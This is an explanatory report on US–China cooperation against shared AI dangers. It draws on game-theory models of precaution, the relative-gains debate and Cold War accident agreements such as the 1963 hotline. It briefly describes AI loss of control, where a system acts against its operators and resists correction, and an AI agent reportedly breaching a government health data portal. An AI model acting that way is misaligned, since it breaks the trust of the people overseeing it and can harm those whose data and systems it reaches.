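# Cooperation between rival states on shared dangers from AI

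## What makes a danger shared between rival states?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Each country wants to beat the other in AI. President Donald Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries agreed to the channel even though a government with that aim might be expected to welcome its rival's accidents and keep quiet about its own.

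A danger is usually considered a shared hazard if an accident would harm both rival states, whichever state's system caused it. The idea is older than AI and does not depend on goodwill. Two neighbouring restaurants may each want the other to close, but if they share a wooden wall, each has reason to worry about a grease fire in the other's kitchen.

### Whose failure, whose harm

Two questions sort the cases: whose system fails, and who suffers for it.

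| | State A suffers | State B suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **State A's system fails** | A's accident hurts A at home | A's accident hurts B across the border |
| **State B's system fails** | B's accident hurts A across the border | B's accident hurts B at home |

Many accidents fill one cell. If A's system fails and only A pays, the accident has stayed at home, and B can look on with indifference or even some pleasure. If only B pays, A has exported the harm, as a factory does when it fouls a river that runs into the next country. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, mentions a case of AI harm abroad, though between allies: Australia said that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

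A danger is shared between two rival states, A and B, when a failure in either state's AI systems would hurt both. If failures in A's systems hurt both states but failures in B's systems hurt only B, then B badly wants A to be careful, but A gains nothing from B's care. B therefore cannot offer its own care in exchange for A's.

A threat is harm that one side chooses to inflict, so it is not a danger that both sides share. States meet threats by deterring, defending or bargaining, and revealing their own weak points to the other side may make matters worse. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, made much the same distinction for AI when she told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, deliberate attacks using AI and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. A victim whose network has just failed may find it hard to tell which has happened.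 Attribution, the work of finding out who caused an incident and whether they meant to, can take time that a government in a crisis may not have.

Misuse by a third party, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group acting for neither government, is a separate problem. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists both accidents and misuse among US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's possible topics for talks with China, in the form of uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The two problems need different remedies. When a gang uses an AI model to plan an attack, the model may be working exactly as its makers built it, so the task is to keep the capability away from the gang. A government may also hope that the gang's targets all lie on the other side, and may even tolerate a gang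 that robs only foreigners.

### When both sides have the same reason to care

Even a danger that fills the whole table can leave two states wanting different things. Their interests in avoiding it are symmetric, meaning that each has about as much reason as the other to prevent it, only under three conditions:

1. The harm reaches both sides, whoever causes it.
2. The harm is of comparable size for each.
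3. Neither side can profit from the harm or escape it alone.

Fire can spread through the wooden wall to both restaurants, but one owner may have much more to lose. If one restaurant holds its owner's life savings and the other is a stall that its owner could replace in a week, the same fire ruins the first owner and inconveniences the second, who will not pay much for sprinklers. Similarly, a country that runs its hospitals and power grid over the internet has more to lose from a runaway computer attack than one that still works largely on paper.

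Even when a danger does equal damage to both sides, one side can profit from it afterwards. Suppose the fire closes both kitchens for a month, but one owner has a second branch across town and his neighbour's customers go there. A danger is also less shared the better one side can protect itself alone. If the owner lines his side of the wall with brick, he has much less reason to press his neighbour to clean up grease. A state can similarly protect itself without its rival's help by cutting critical networks off from the internet or keeping spare equipment. Few real dangers will fully meet all three conditions, so it makes more sense to ask how far a danger meets them than whether it does.

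A state's exposure is the harm it would suffer from a given accident, wherever the accident starts. Two states with equal exposure may still want different outcomes, because exposure is only one of the things a government weighs.

Another factor is what a state gives up by taking precautions, the steps that make an accident in its own systems less likely or less harmful. Longer testing before release, for example, mostly takes time, and a delay affects the leader of a race differently from the follower. At a panel discussion covered by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States has the advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A slowdown that bound both countries would tend to keep the United States ahead, while a slowdown by the United States alone could lose it the lead.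 Both governments have reacted roughly as this would predict. Beijing says it is concerned about AI safety but opposes steps that might keep it from closing the gap, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Either government could hold its position and still feel endangered by AI.

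A government that wants its rival weaker may treat the rival's losses as partial compensation for its own. So two governments could face the same damage from an accident and still differ in how much they would give up to prevent it, because one is more hostile than the other.

They may also disagree about how likely the accident is, or about whose system will probably cause it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks is to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The two governments would have little need for that conversation if equal exposure had already given them the same view. States can also share a danger and still have different interests. In November 2026 remarks reported by The Straits Times, Bessent described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks but also warned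 that "our interests will not always coincide".

### Conflict with a common interest inside it

In his classic book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that two enemies rarely want exactly opposite things. He called such total opposition "pure conflict", and thought that even a war would fit this description only if the aim was to exterminate the other side. Most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other decides to do and some outcomes are worse than others for both.

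Schelling also described the idea with a graph. Each possible outcome of a conflict is a point, with one side's result on the horizontal axis and the other side's on the vertical. In pure conflict, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, so any change that is better for one side is worse for the other. In pure common interest, they lie on a line that slopes up. He called everything in between a mixed-motive game, in which the line between at least one pair of outcomes slopes down and the line between at least one other pair slopes up. For the restaurants, the line slopes down between outcomes that differ only in who gets the Saturday trade, and up between outcomes that differ only in whether the building burns.

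Rival states have trouble managing a shared danger partly because the steps that reduce it can also affect their competition. A safety test delays a product, and a frank account of an accident can reveal what a system is able to do. In his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had long known that conflict could exist alongside common interest but had thought the two were separable until he read the book. If they were separable, governments could negotiate safety without affecting their competition, and shared dangers would be much easier to deal with.

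Schelling defines winning as gaining by the standard of one's own values, not relative to the adversary. But a government may well value its rival's decline. If two governments cared only about the gap between them, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and no danger, however terrible, would give them a reason to cooperate. The case for cooperation therefore rests on the assumption that rivals care about their own losses more than they enjoy each other's.

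### Payoffs, best responses and two games

Arguments about mixed motives use a few terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, including everything the player cares about, not only money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a paper on the work of that year's Nobel laureates in economics, notes in a footnote that someone who cares about the other player's income may rationally choose differently from what the cash amounts suggest. The same must be true of someone who resents that income. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

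In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The restaurant owners are in one if installing sprinklers would cost each of them more than the protection is worth to him, but less than it is worth to the two businesses together. Neither then installs them, although each would like the other to.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The owners are in this position if sprinklers are worth buying only when the kitchen next door is safe from fire. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes two generals who agree that war is undesirable and who prepare for peace as long as each thinks the other is doing the same. If one begins to suspect the other, his best response may be to prepare for war, because he would rather fight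 than live under occupation. Schelling thought peace was the most plausible outcome when both sides are rational and certain of each other's payoffs, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could spread until the peace collapsed.

Reassurance may be enough to produce cooperation in an assurance game. It does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where an owner saves money by not buying sprinklers even if he knows his neighbour has bought them. He will buy them only if something changes his payoffs, such as a fine or the prospect that the neighbour will retaliate next year.

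Which game two states are playing depends on how they rank the outcomes, so it cannot be determined from the danger alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory, where each can mobilise its army or hold back. If war is the worst outcome for both, a country that expects its opponent to mobilise does best to hold back. If both would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of giving way, each does best to mobilise whatever the other does, and the dispute is a prisoner's dilemma.

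### Three candidates

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Governments have not agreed how serious the harm must be, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new US-China channel. Three possible shared dangers nonetheless stand out: cyber incidents, loss of control over AI systems, and military escalation that neither side intends.

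Here, a cyber incident means an accident in which an AI agent breaks into or disables computers that its operators never meant it to affect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Their position is similar to that of a driver who is still at the wheel but whose brakes have failed on a hill.

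AI could contribute to unintended escalation, where a conflict grows beyond what either side wanted, by malfunctioning or by acting in ways that the other side misreads. In a passage quoted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

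That scene can go wrong in two ways. In accidental escalation, a conflict grows through malfunction, error or an unauthorised act, as when the householder stumbles and his gun goes off. In inadvertent escalation, it grows because one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line the other side has drawn. The householder might step sideways to see the burglar better, for example, without knowing that the burglar has decided to shoot if anyone moves towards the door. A better safety catch on the gun would reduce the risk of accidental escalation but not of inadvertent escalation.

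According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Human involvement mainly guards against a machine malfunctioning or acting without authorisation. It protects less against inadvertent escalation, because a human officer can also cross a line without knowing it is there.

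## When does it pay rivals to reduce a shared danger together?

Two rivals that share a danger each have a reason to want it reduced. But each government has to spend its own money and time on precautions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the government must spend, how much harm the precautions prevent, what its rival is likely to do, and how much it welcomes its rival's losses. A small model makes it easier to vary these factors one at a time. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an AI accident is or how much damage it would do.

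### Two states and one precaution

Two identical states each run a dangerous technology and must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to take a precaution that costs 30. A careful state takes it and has no accidents, while a careless state does not and has a 50% chance of one. An accident in either state costs each state 100, and a second accident adds nothing because there is nothing left to damage.

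If both states are careful, each loses only the 30 it spent. If A is careful and B is careless, A spends 30 and still has a 50% chance of losing 100 to B's accident, so its expected loss is 80. B runs the same risk but saves the 30, so its expected loss is 50. If both are careless, there is only a 25% chance that neither has an accident and both escape harm, so each has an expected loss of 75.

| A's expected loss | B is careful | B is careless |
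|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 30 | 80 |
| **A is careless** | 50 | 75 |

If B is careful, A does better to be careful too, and if B is careless, A does slightly better to be careless. The same is true for B. Both would rather they were both careful than both careless, so they are playing an assurance game.

The pattern arises because A's precaution, which costs 30, reduces the risk more when B is careful too. If B is careful, A's precaution cuts the risk from 50% to zero, which saves A an expected 50. If B is careless, it cuts the risk only from 75% to 50%, which saves 25, because half the time B would have an accident anyway and A's spending would make no difference.

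Being careful can be A's better choice even if A doubts that B will be careful. Let p be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. A's expected loss is then 80 − 50p if it is careful and 75 − 25p if it is careless. The two are equal when p is 0.2, so A does better by being careful if it thinks B is more than 20% likely to be careful. The threshold is low because being careful adds only 5 to A's loss if B is careless, but reduces it by 20 if B is careful.

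Still, two careless states could stay careless indefinitely, because neither can improve its position by changing course alone. Mutual neglect is therefore an equilibrium, just as mutual care is. A government that plans for the worst case would even choose to be careless, since a careful state could lose 80 and a careless one at most 75. The political scientist Arthur Stein described this trap in a 1982 article that he reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate*, but he did not think it was serious. He argued that as long as each side knows what the other wants, both will settle on the outcome they both like best, and at most they need some assurance. In extradition, for example, some states hand over fugitives on an informal promise of the same in return, while others first want a treaty, which only has to provide assurance.

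In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis warned that cooperative policies that reward everyone if others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not", and that states know this. Disarming alone could lead to a state's destruction, but in the model, being careful alone costs only 5 more than neglect. Jervis was concerned with the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, according to the definition quoted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. Precautions against accidents, such as a fence around dangerous machinery, make the neighbours safer as well. So a state that overestimates its rival's goodwill and takes a precaution alone wastes some money but does not expose itself to attack, unless the precaution slows it down in a race.

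The result depends on the cost of the precaution. If it cost less than 25, each state would take it whatever the other did, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Between 25 and 50, the states face the assurance game above. Between 50 and 75, they face a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither is hostile to the other. Above 75, preventing the accident costs more than the accident itself.

### Weakest links and common aversions

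Safety from a shared danger is a public good, which means both states benefit from it whether or not they contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that the amount of a public good can depend on contributions in ways other than the sum that economists had traditionally assumed. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available equals the smallest contribution, so any one contributor can hold down the total. If neighbours each build the stretch of sea wall in front of their own house, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

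The states in the model are close to the weakest-link case, because A cannot make up for B's carelessness by being twice as careful at home. But one careful state still lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. In a pure weakest-link case it would not lower the risk at all, so a state that was careful alone would lose 105 and would need much more confidence in its rival before spending anything.

Theory predicts that people will leave the work to others least often when the weakest link sets the total, and most often when the best shot does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this in laboratory experiments. Their players moved in sequence, which helps a lot in a game like this one. If A moves first and B can see what A did, B will match A. A is then choosing between losing 30 and losing 75, so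 it will choose care. Governments can rarely watch each other's precautions so easily, and laboratory players are not usually trying to weaken each other.

How much one state's care depends on the other's also varies with how common accidents are. Suppose a careless state has a 5% chance of an accident rather than 50%, but each state loses 1,000 in an accident rather than 100. A careless state beside a careful one still expects to lose 50, and a careful state beside a careless one still expects to lose 80. But if both are careless, each now expects to lose 97.5, because two rare accidents seldom coincide. Care is now the better choice even if the rival is careless. With rare disasters, a state's decision therefore depends less on reassurance about its rival and more on whether its own precautions are worth taking. A government that won't act on a rare and terrible risk until its rival does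 is probably reasoning badly, unless it has some other motive.

In what Stein calls a dilemma of "common aversions", both sides want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about which alternative is best. Only some shared dangers fit this description. Two drivers who reach a crossroads together both want to avoid a crash, but neither wants to wait. They need a rule, such as giving way to the car on the right. Stein argues that such a rule enforces itself, because a driver who ignores it is likely to crash. International aviation works in much the same way. Air traffic control centres must have English speakers on duty so that pilots and controllers always have a language in common, and nobody has to police pilots' compliance because pilots want to be understood.

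In the model, both states prefer the same outcome, so their problem is like extradition rather than the crossroads. Real rivals can face both kinds of problem in the same danger. For example, they might agree that they should warn each other of accidents, but each might want its own definition of an accident. They could argue about the definition for a long time, but once they settled it, neither would gain by secretly using a different one. And when one state's precaution is enough to protect both, as under the best-shot rule, each would prefer that the other take it.

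### What rivalry changes

So far each state has cared only about its own losses. A rival also gets some satisfaction from the other side's. The rivalry weight, r, measures how much: at r = 0 a state is indifferent to its rival's losses, and at r = 1 it values a unit of loss to its rival as much as avoiding a unit of its own. Its payoff is therefore

payoff = −(own loss) + r × (rival's loss).

If both states are careful, each loses 30 and gets 30r back in satisfaction at the other's loss, for a payoff of −30(1 − r). If both are careless, the payoff is −75(1 − r). Each state therefore does better by 45(1 − r) when both are careful, which is positive for every r below 1. Even a very hostile state, with r at 0.9, prefers mutual care, though only by 4.5. Moving from mutual carelessness to mutual care reduces each state's loss by 45, so the gap between them does not change, and a government that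 worries about falling behind has no reason to object.

Each state can choose only how careful it will be, not whether its rival will be careful too, and hostility matters a lot in that choice.

Suppose B is careful and A is deciding whether to be. If A is careless and has an accident, both states lose 100. At r = 0.4, A counts B's loss as a gain of 40, so the accident is only as bad for A as a loss of 60. A 50% chance of it is as bad as a loss of 30, which is what the precaution costs. Above 0.4, A would rather keep the money and take the risk, because its hostility lowers the value it places on preventing the accident while the precaution still costs 30. When the two states decide jointly whether to pay, B's spending partly offsets A's own in A's eyes. When A decides alone, B spends 30 either way, so B's spending doesn't affect A's choice.

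At r = 0.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| A's payoff at r = 0.5 | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | −15 | −55 |
| **A is careless** | −10 | −37.5 |

A and B now each do better by being careless, whatever the other does, so they end up at −37.5 each when they could have had −15 each by both being careful. The danger, the damage, the odds and what each gives up to take the precaution are all unchanged. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma only because the two governments dislike each other more.

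Rivalry makes cooperation harder well before r reaches 0.4. The confidence that A needs in B is (0.2 + r)/(1 − r). With no rivalry that is 20%, as before. It rises to 33% at r = 0.1, 50% at 0.2, 71% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. Two mildly hostile governments might both prefer to be careful together and still fail to do so because neither is sure enough of the other. Hostility also tends to reduce governments' trust in each other, which makes the required confidence harder to reach.

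A larger danger, by contrast, makes states more willing to take precautions. When the rival is careful, the tipping point is 1 minus the ratio of the precaution's cost to the expected harm it prevents. In the example, that is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4. If accidents were just as likely but did 1,000 in harm to each state instead of 100, it would be 1 − 30/500, or 0.94, and only a state that hated its rival almost as much as it valued itself would be careless. So it makes sense that states have found it easier to cooperate against nuclear accidents than against minor nuisances. But the tipping point depends on what governments believe about the danger, and it will be much lower for a government that thinks an accident very unlikely or expects its own side to suffer little harm.

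The two games call for different agreements. Stein calls the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma of common interests, and argues that the parties can solve it only through "collaboration", in which they define cheating and set up checks to detect it. His example is the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons and went to great lengths over compliance. Coffee producers needed similar rules and checks to share out the world market, because any one of them could profit by quietly selling more. In the assurance game at r = 0.2, it may be enough for each state to state credibly that it is taking care.

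A government may not know which of the two games it is in, since it cannot observe its rival's r. Real governments also have more than two options. They can take half a precaution, delay, or offer inspections in return for something else. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article by the political scientist Harrison Wagner, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that it would be more useful to model how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The model in this section is best at showing the direction of each factor's effect, but it cannot show that the tipping point between two particular governments is close to 0.4.

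### Meeting again next year

Players in a prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate if they expect to meet again. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that states can pursue common interests even though no world government enforces their agreements. In the same symposium, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that cooperation is easier when the future matters more to both sides, which they called the shadow of the future. They argued that it also helps if each side has reliable information about what the other is doing and can respond quickly. The two sides don't have to be friends. In the First World War, some opposing units on the Western Front held back from killing each other for long periods, against their commanders' orders. Each faced the same enemy the next day and could expect a reply in kind.

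Suppose the two states at r = 0.5 now face the same choice every year. They adopt the rule that both are careful until one is careless, after which neither is careful again. A state that cheats gains 5 that year, getting −10 instead of −15, but loses 22.5 in every later year, getting −37.5 instead of −15.

Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how much the state cares about later years. Let w be the weight it gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, with the year after that weighted at w², and so on. All the later losses together are then worth 22.5 × w/(1 − w) today, which outweighs the gain of 5 once w reaches about 0.18. A government would therefore keep to the rule even if it valued next year's payoff at only a fifth of this year's. Few governments are impatient enough to break it, though a leader who expects to lose power soon might be.

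The more hostile the states are, the more weight they must give to the future in order to cooperate. The required weight is 0.36 at r = 0.6, 0.69 at 0.8 and 0.85 at 0.9. It approaches 1 as r approaches 1, because the states have less and less to lose from retaliation.

All these figures are for the case where each side always finds out when the other has cheated. If B had only a one in ten chance each year of discovering A's carelessness, the future weight needed at r = 0.5 would rise from 0.18 to 0.69. If B never discovered it, no weight below 1 would be enough, since B would go on being careful and A would keep gaining 5 a year. Carelessness is also harder to detect than most kinds of cheating, because a state that skips a safety test has no object to hide, as it would if it built forbidden missiles.

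In the model, careful states never have accidents, so any accident that B can trace to A proves that A was careless. If accidents were B's only way of finding out, and B could always tell whose they were, B would catch A half the time, and the two could sustain care at a future weight of about 0.31. In real life, careful states do have accidents, and if each side treated every accident as proof of bad faith, they would sooner or later abandon a good agreement through bad luck.

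A catastrophe creates a different difficulty, because retaliation happens in later years, and there may be no later years after a bad enough accident. If A cheats and its accident destroys both governments, B cannot punish A, and A knows this beforehand. Retaliation is also impossible when both sides expect an agreement to matter only once. If they know which year will be the last, neither has any reason to be careful that year. Since both will then be careless whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to be careful the year before, and so on back to the first year.

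Stein thought that this problem was general. He accepted that cooperation can emerge in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, but argued that international politics rarely meets the conditions. States can disappear, so they must treat the game as one that may end, and the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation will lead them to defect unless they have an agreement. He may be too pessimistic about ordinary dangers, since a future weight of 0.18 allows for a high chance that the game will end. His point seems right for a catastrophe, although the greater harm also gives states more reason to be careful. If each side would lose 1,000 in an accident, most states would be careful without any threat of retaliation. The difficult case is a disaster that would end the game but that one government considers too unlikely to justify giving up 30 to guard against it.

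Retaliation in this game is also odder than answering a rival's tariffs with tariffs, because a country retaliates by becoming careless itself, which makes an accident at home more likely. The threat is believable in the model, since B is better off being careless once it expects A to stay careless. It is harder to imagine a government announcing that it will stop testing its own systems because its rival has stopped. A government would be more likely to retaliate in another area, such as trade, and the agreement would then depend on how much the two countries had to lose there.

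### The dispute over relative gains

For much of the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued about what the rivalry weight stands for. Realists, who hold that states with no authority above them must look after their own survival, emphasized relative gains, meaning how much a state gains from an agreement compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco made the best-known case in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state cares less about doing well than about preventing others from advancing in relative capability, and that it will turn down an agreement that would bring it large gains if its partner would gain more.

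Grieco also put the idea in a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, the state's utility is

U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how sensitive it is to gaps between them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco as holding that k is always above zero, even between allies.

The formula is the rivalry weight in another form, with r = k/(1 + k). Multiplying out the formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k doesn't change which outcome the state prefers, and leaves V − [k/(1 + k)]W. Since the payoffs V and W are losses with a minus sign, this equals k/(1 + k) times the rival's loss, minus the state's own loss. A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, a k of 4 to 0.8 and a k of 9 to 0.9, and r stays below 1 however large k becomes.

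When both sides gain equally, the gap W − V is zero and k drops out of the formula, so even the most sensitive of Grieco's states prefers mutual care to mutual neglect. The only exception is a state that cares about nothing except the gap, an attitude that Stein calls difference maximisation. The formula therefore does not show that rivals cannot gain from cooperating.

On the other hand, the formula supports Grieco's pessimism about whether states will keep their agreements. If k is above two-thirds, r rises above 0.4 and the model's assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At that threshold, a government minds each unit of the gap two-thirds as much as it minds a unit of its own loss, which is not an extreme level of concern.

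Lieshout accepted the basic assumptions of realism but thought Grieco had drawn too gloomy a conclusion from them. He imagined a state that would gain 25 from an agreement while its partner gained 60. By Grieco's verbal argument, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. But Grieco's formula subtracts the gap in gains, weighted by a factor k, from the state's own gain. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had left out the status quo. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance but join anyway, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. This point applies with some force to shared dangers, because a state that refuses to cooperate still faces the danger.

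Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell replied to the realists in separate articles in 1991. Snidal argued that concern for relative gains harms cooperation most when there are only two states. With more than two, a state that turns down a deal with one partner may fall behind all the others that accept theirs. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect cooperation in a contest that two countries dominate. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute gains, but they worry about falling behind because a rival could use its advantage to attack them. If war would do both sides enough damage that neither would start one, relative gains matter much less and cooperation becomes possible.

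Powell's argument suggests that r depends on what a rival could do with an advantage, and isn't a fixed measure of how much two governments dislike each other. The same two governments might have a high r when they negotiate about missiles and a low one when they negotiate about fire safety. The argument also suggests that negotiators could aim for precautions that give neither side anything useful in a war.

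In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was more constructive, but said that it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Keohane and Martin (1995), who defended the view that international institutions can make a difference, still called relative gains a "muddled question". Jervis, in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, later suggested that realists and neoliberals disagreed about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states are looking for security, and not about how much conflict there is in the world.

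In the model, the conflict at r = 0.5 is unnecessary in this sense, because both governments would prefer −15 to the −37.5 they get. Because their positions are symmetric, both can gain from being careful together however hostile they are, unless they care only about the gap between them. But that shared gain doesn't ensure that either will keep an agreement. Below the tipping point, each will be careful if it trusts the other enough. Above it, each has a reason to cheat even if it trusts the other completely, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a later penalty that they would mind.

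## How did Cold War enemies cooperate against accidents?

Between 1963 and 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements meant to keep accidents from starting a war or causing avoidable harm. The two countries spent four decades preparing to destroy each other, so these agreements suggest that hostility alone does not prevent rivals from cooperating on a shared danger.

The reasoning behind such agreements predates the first of them. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and can therefore gain by cooperating even on military matters. They used "arms control" to mean any such cooperation, including informal understandings, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons. They worried particularly about forces that have an advantage if they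 strike first. A government with such forces has little time to find out whether a strange radar signal is an accident or an attack, and it knows that its opponent has just as little time.

### The hotline, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated through ordinary diplomatic channels, which sometimes delayed their messages by many hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess Moscow's intentions, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020).

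People had suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow as early as 1958, but the two governments agreed to one only after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed it in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed a memorandum on 20 June. The link began working on 30 August, less than a year after the crisis. It used a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone people often imagine.

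The memorandum required very little. Each government had to ensure that the other's messages reached its own leader promptly, according to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of a 1984 agreement that later expanded the hotline. The Americans thought both sides should generally keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither side had to send messages, answer them or tell the truth in them, and neither gave up any weapons. Kennedy (1963) called the memorandum "a limited but practical step forward".

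A hotline is a pure weakest-link good, because a line with a machine at only one end is useless. It also costs almost nothing compared with the damage from a nuclear war, so even a very hostile government has reason to install its end. Once installed, the hotline's value depends on how leaders use it.

The best case for the hotline comes from the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet governments exchanged twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

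Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, the two powers might clash, with catastrophic results. Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria in response. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment. That may be a little unfair, since Kosygin could have threatened Johnson by other means, and a clear threat is less likely to be misread than a garbled one. But the exchange shows that faster communication isn't necessarily calmer.

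Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recalled doing so during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. President Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Both governments have still kept the line working since 1963 and moved it from teletype to satellite, fax and email, which suggests they find it useful.

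### The Accident Measures Agreement, 1971

The second agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), not in response to any single accident. In early sessions, the two delegations found that both were worried about accidental war, and set up one working group on nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline. Both groups finished before the main talks did, and the governments signed the results on 30 September 1971.

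The text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), is only nine short articles long. The main duties are these:

- Each side keeps up its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and improves them "as it deems necessary".
- Each side immediately notifies the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.
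- Each side also gives immediate notice if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems, and this could create a risk of war.
- Each side announces in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The two sides were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline. The 1963 memorandum had set up that line, and the new agreement specified some of its uses.

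The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents left each government much discretion. Neither could inspect the other's safeguards or demand better ones, and neither had to explain what measures, such as coded locks, kept its weapons out of unauthorised hands. Each government also judged for itself whether an incident could lead to war and so had to be reported. It could reasonably decide that it did not have to report a bomb that burned on a runway deep inside its own country without exploding.

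Governments have the most reason to honour the duty to notify when notification matters most. If a Soviet missile had launched by accident towards Alaska, the Americans would have seen it coming, so Moscow would have gained nothing by keeping quiet and had good reason to explain before they responded. Convincing the Americans would have been harder, since a government planning a real attack might offer the same explanation. Advance notice of missile tests helps a little, because a government that regularly and accurately announces its launches gives the other side some record to judge it by.

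The agreement's effect is hard to judge. No accidental nuclear war followed, but none had happened before 1971 either. An agreement of this kind may go unused for decades because there are no accidents for it to cover or because governments decide not to report them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

The third agreement dealt with dangerous encounters at sea, which were frequent enough to be counted. From the mid-1960s, when the Soviet navy began operating far from home, its ships aimed weapons at American aircraft carriers and their escorts, fired flares, blinded crews with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had taken part as a captain in 1962 and later led the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". The naval historian David Winkler, who quotes him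 in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), adds that Zumwalt admitted both sides were playing.

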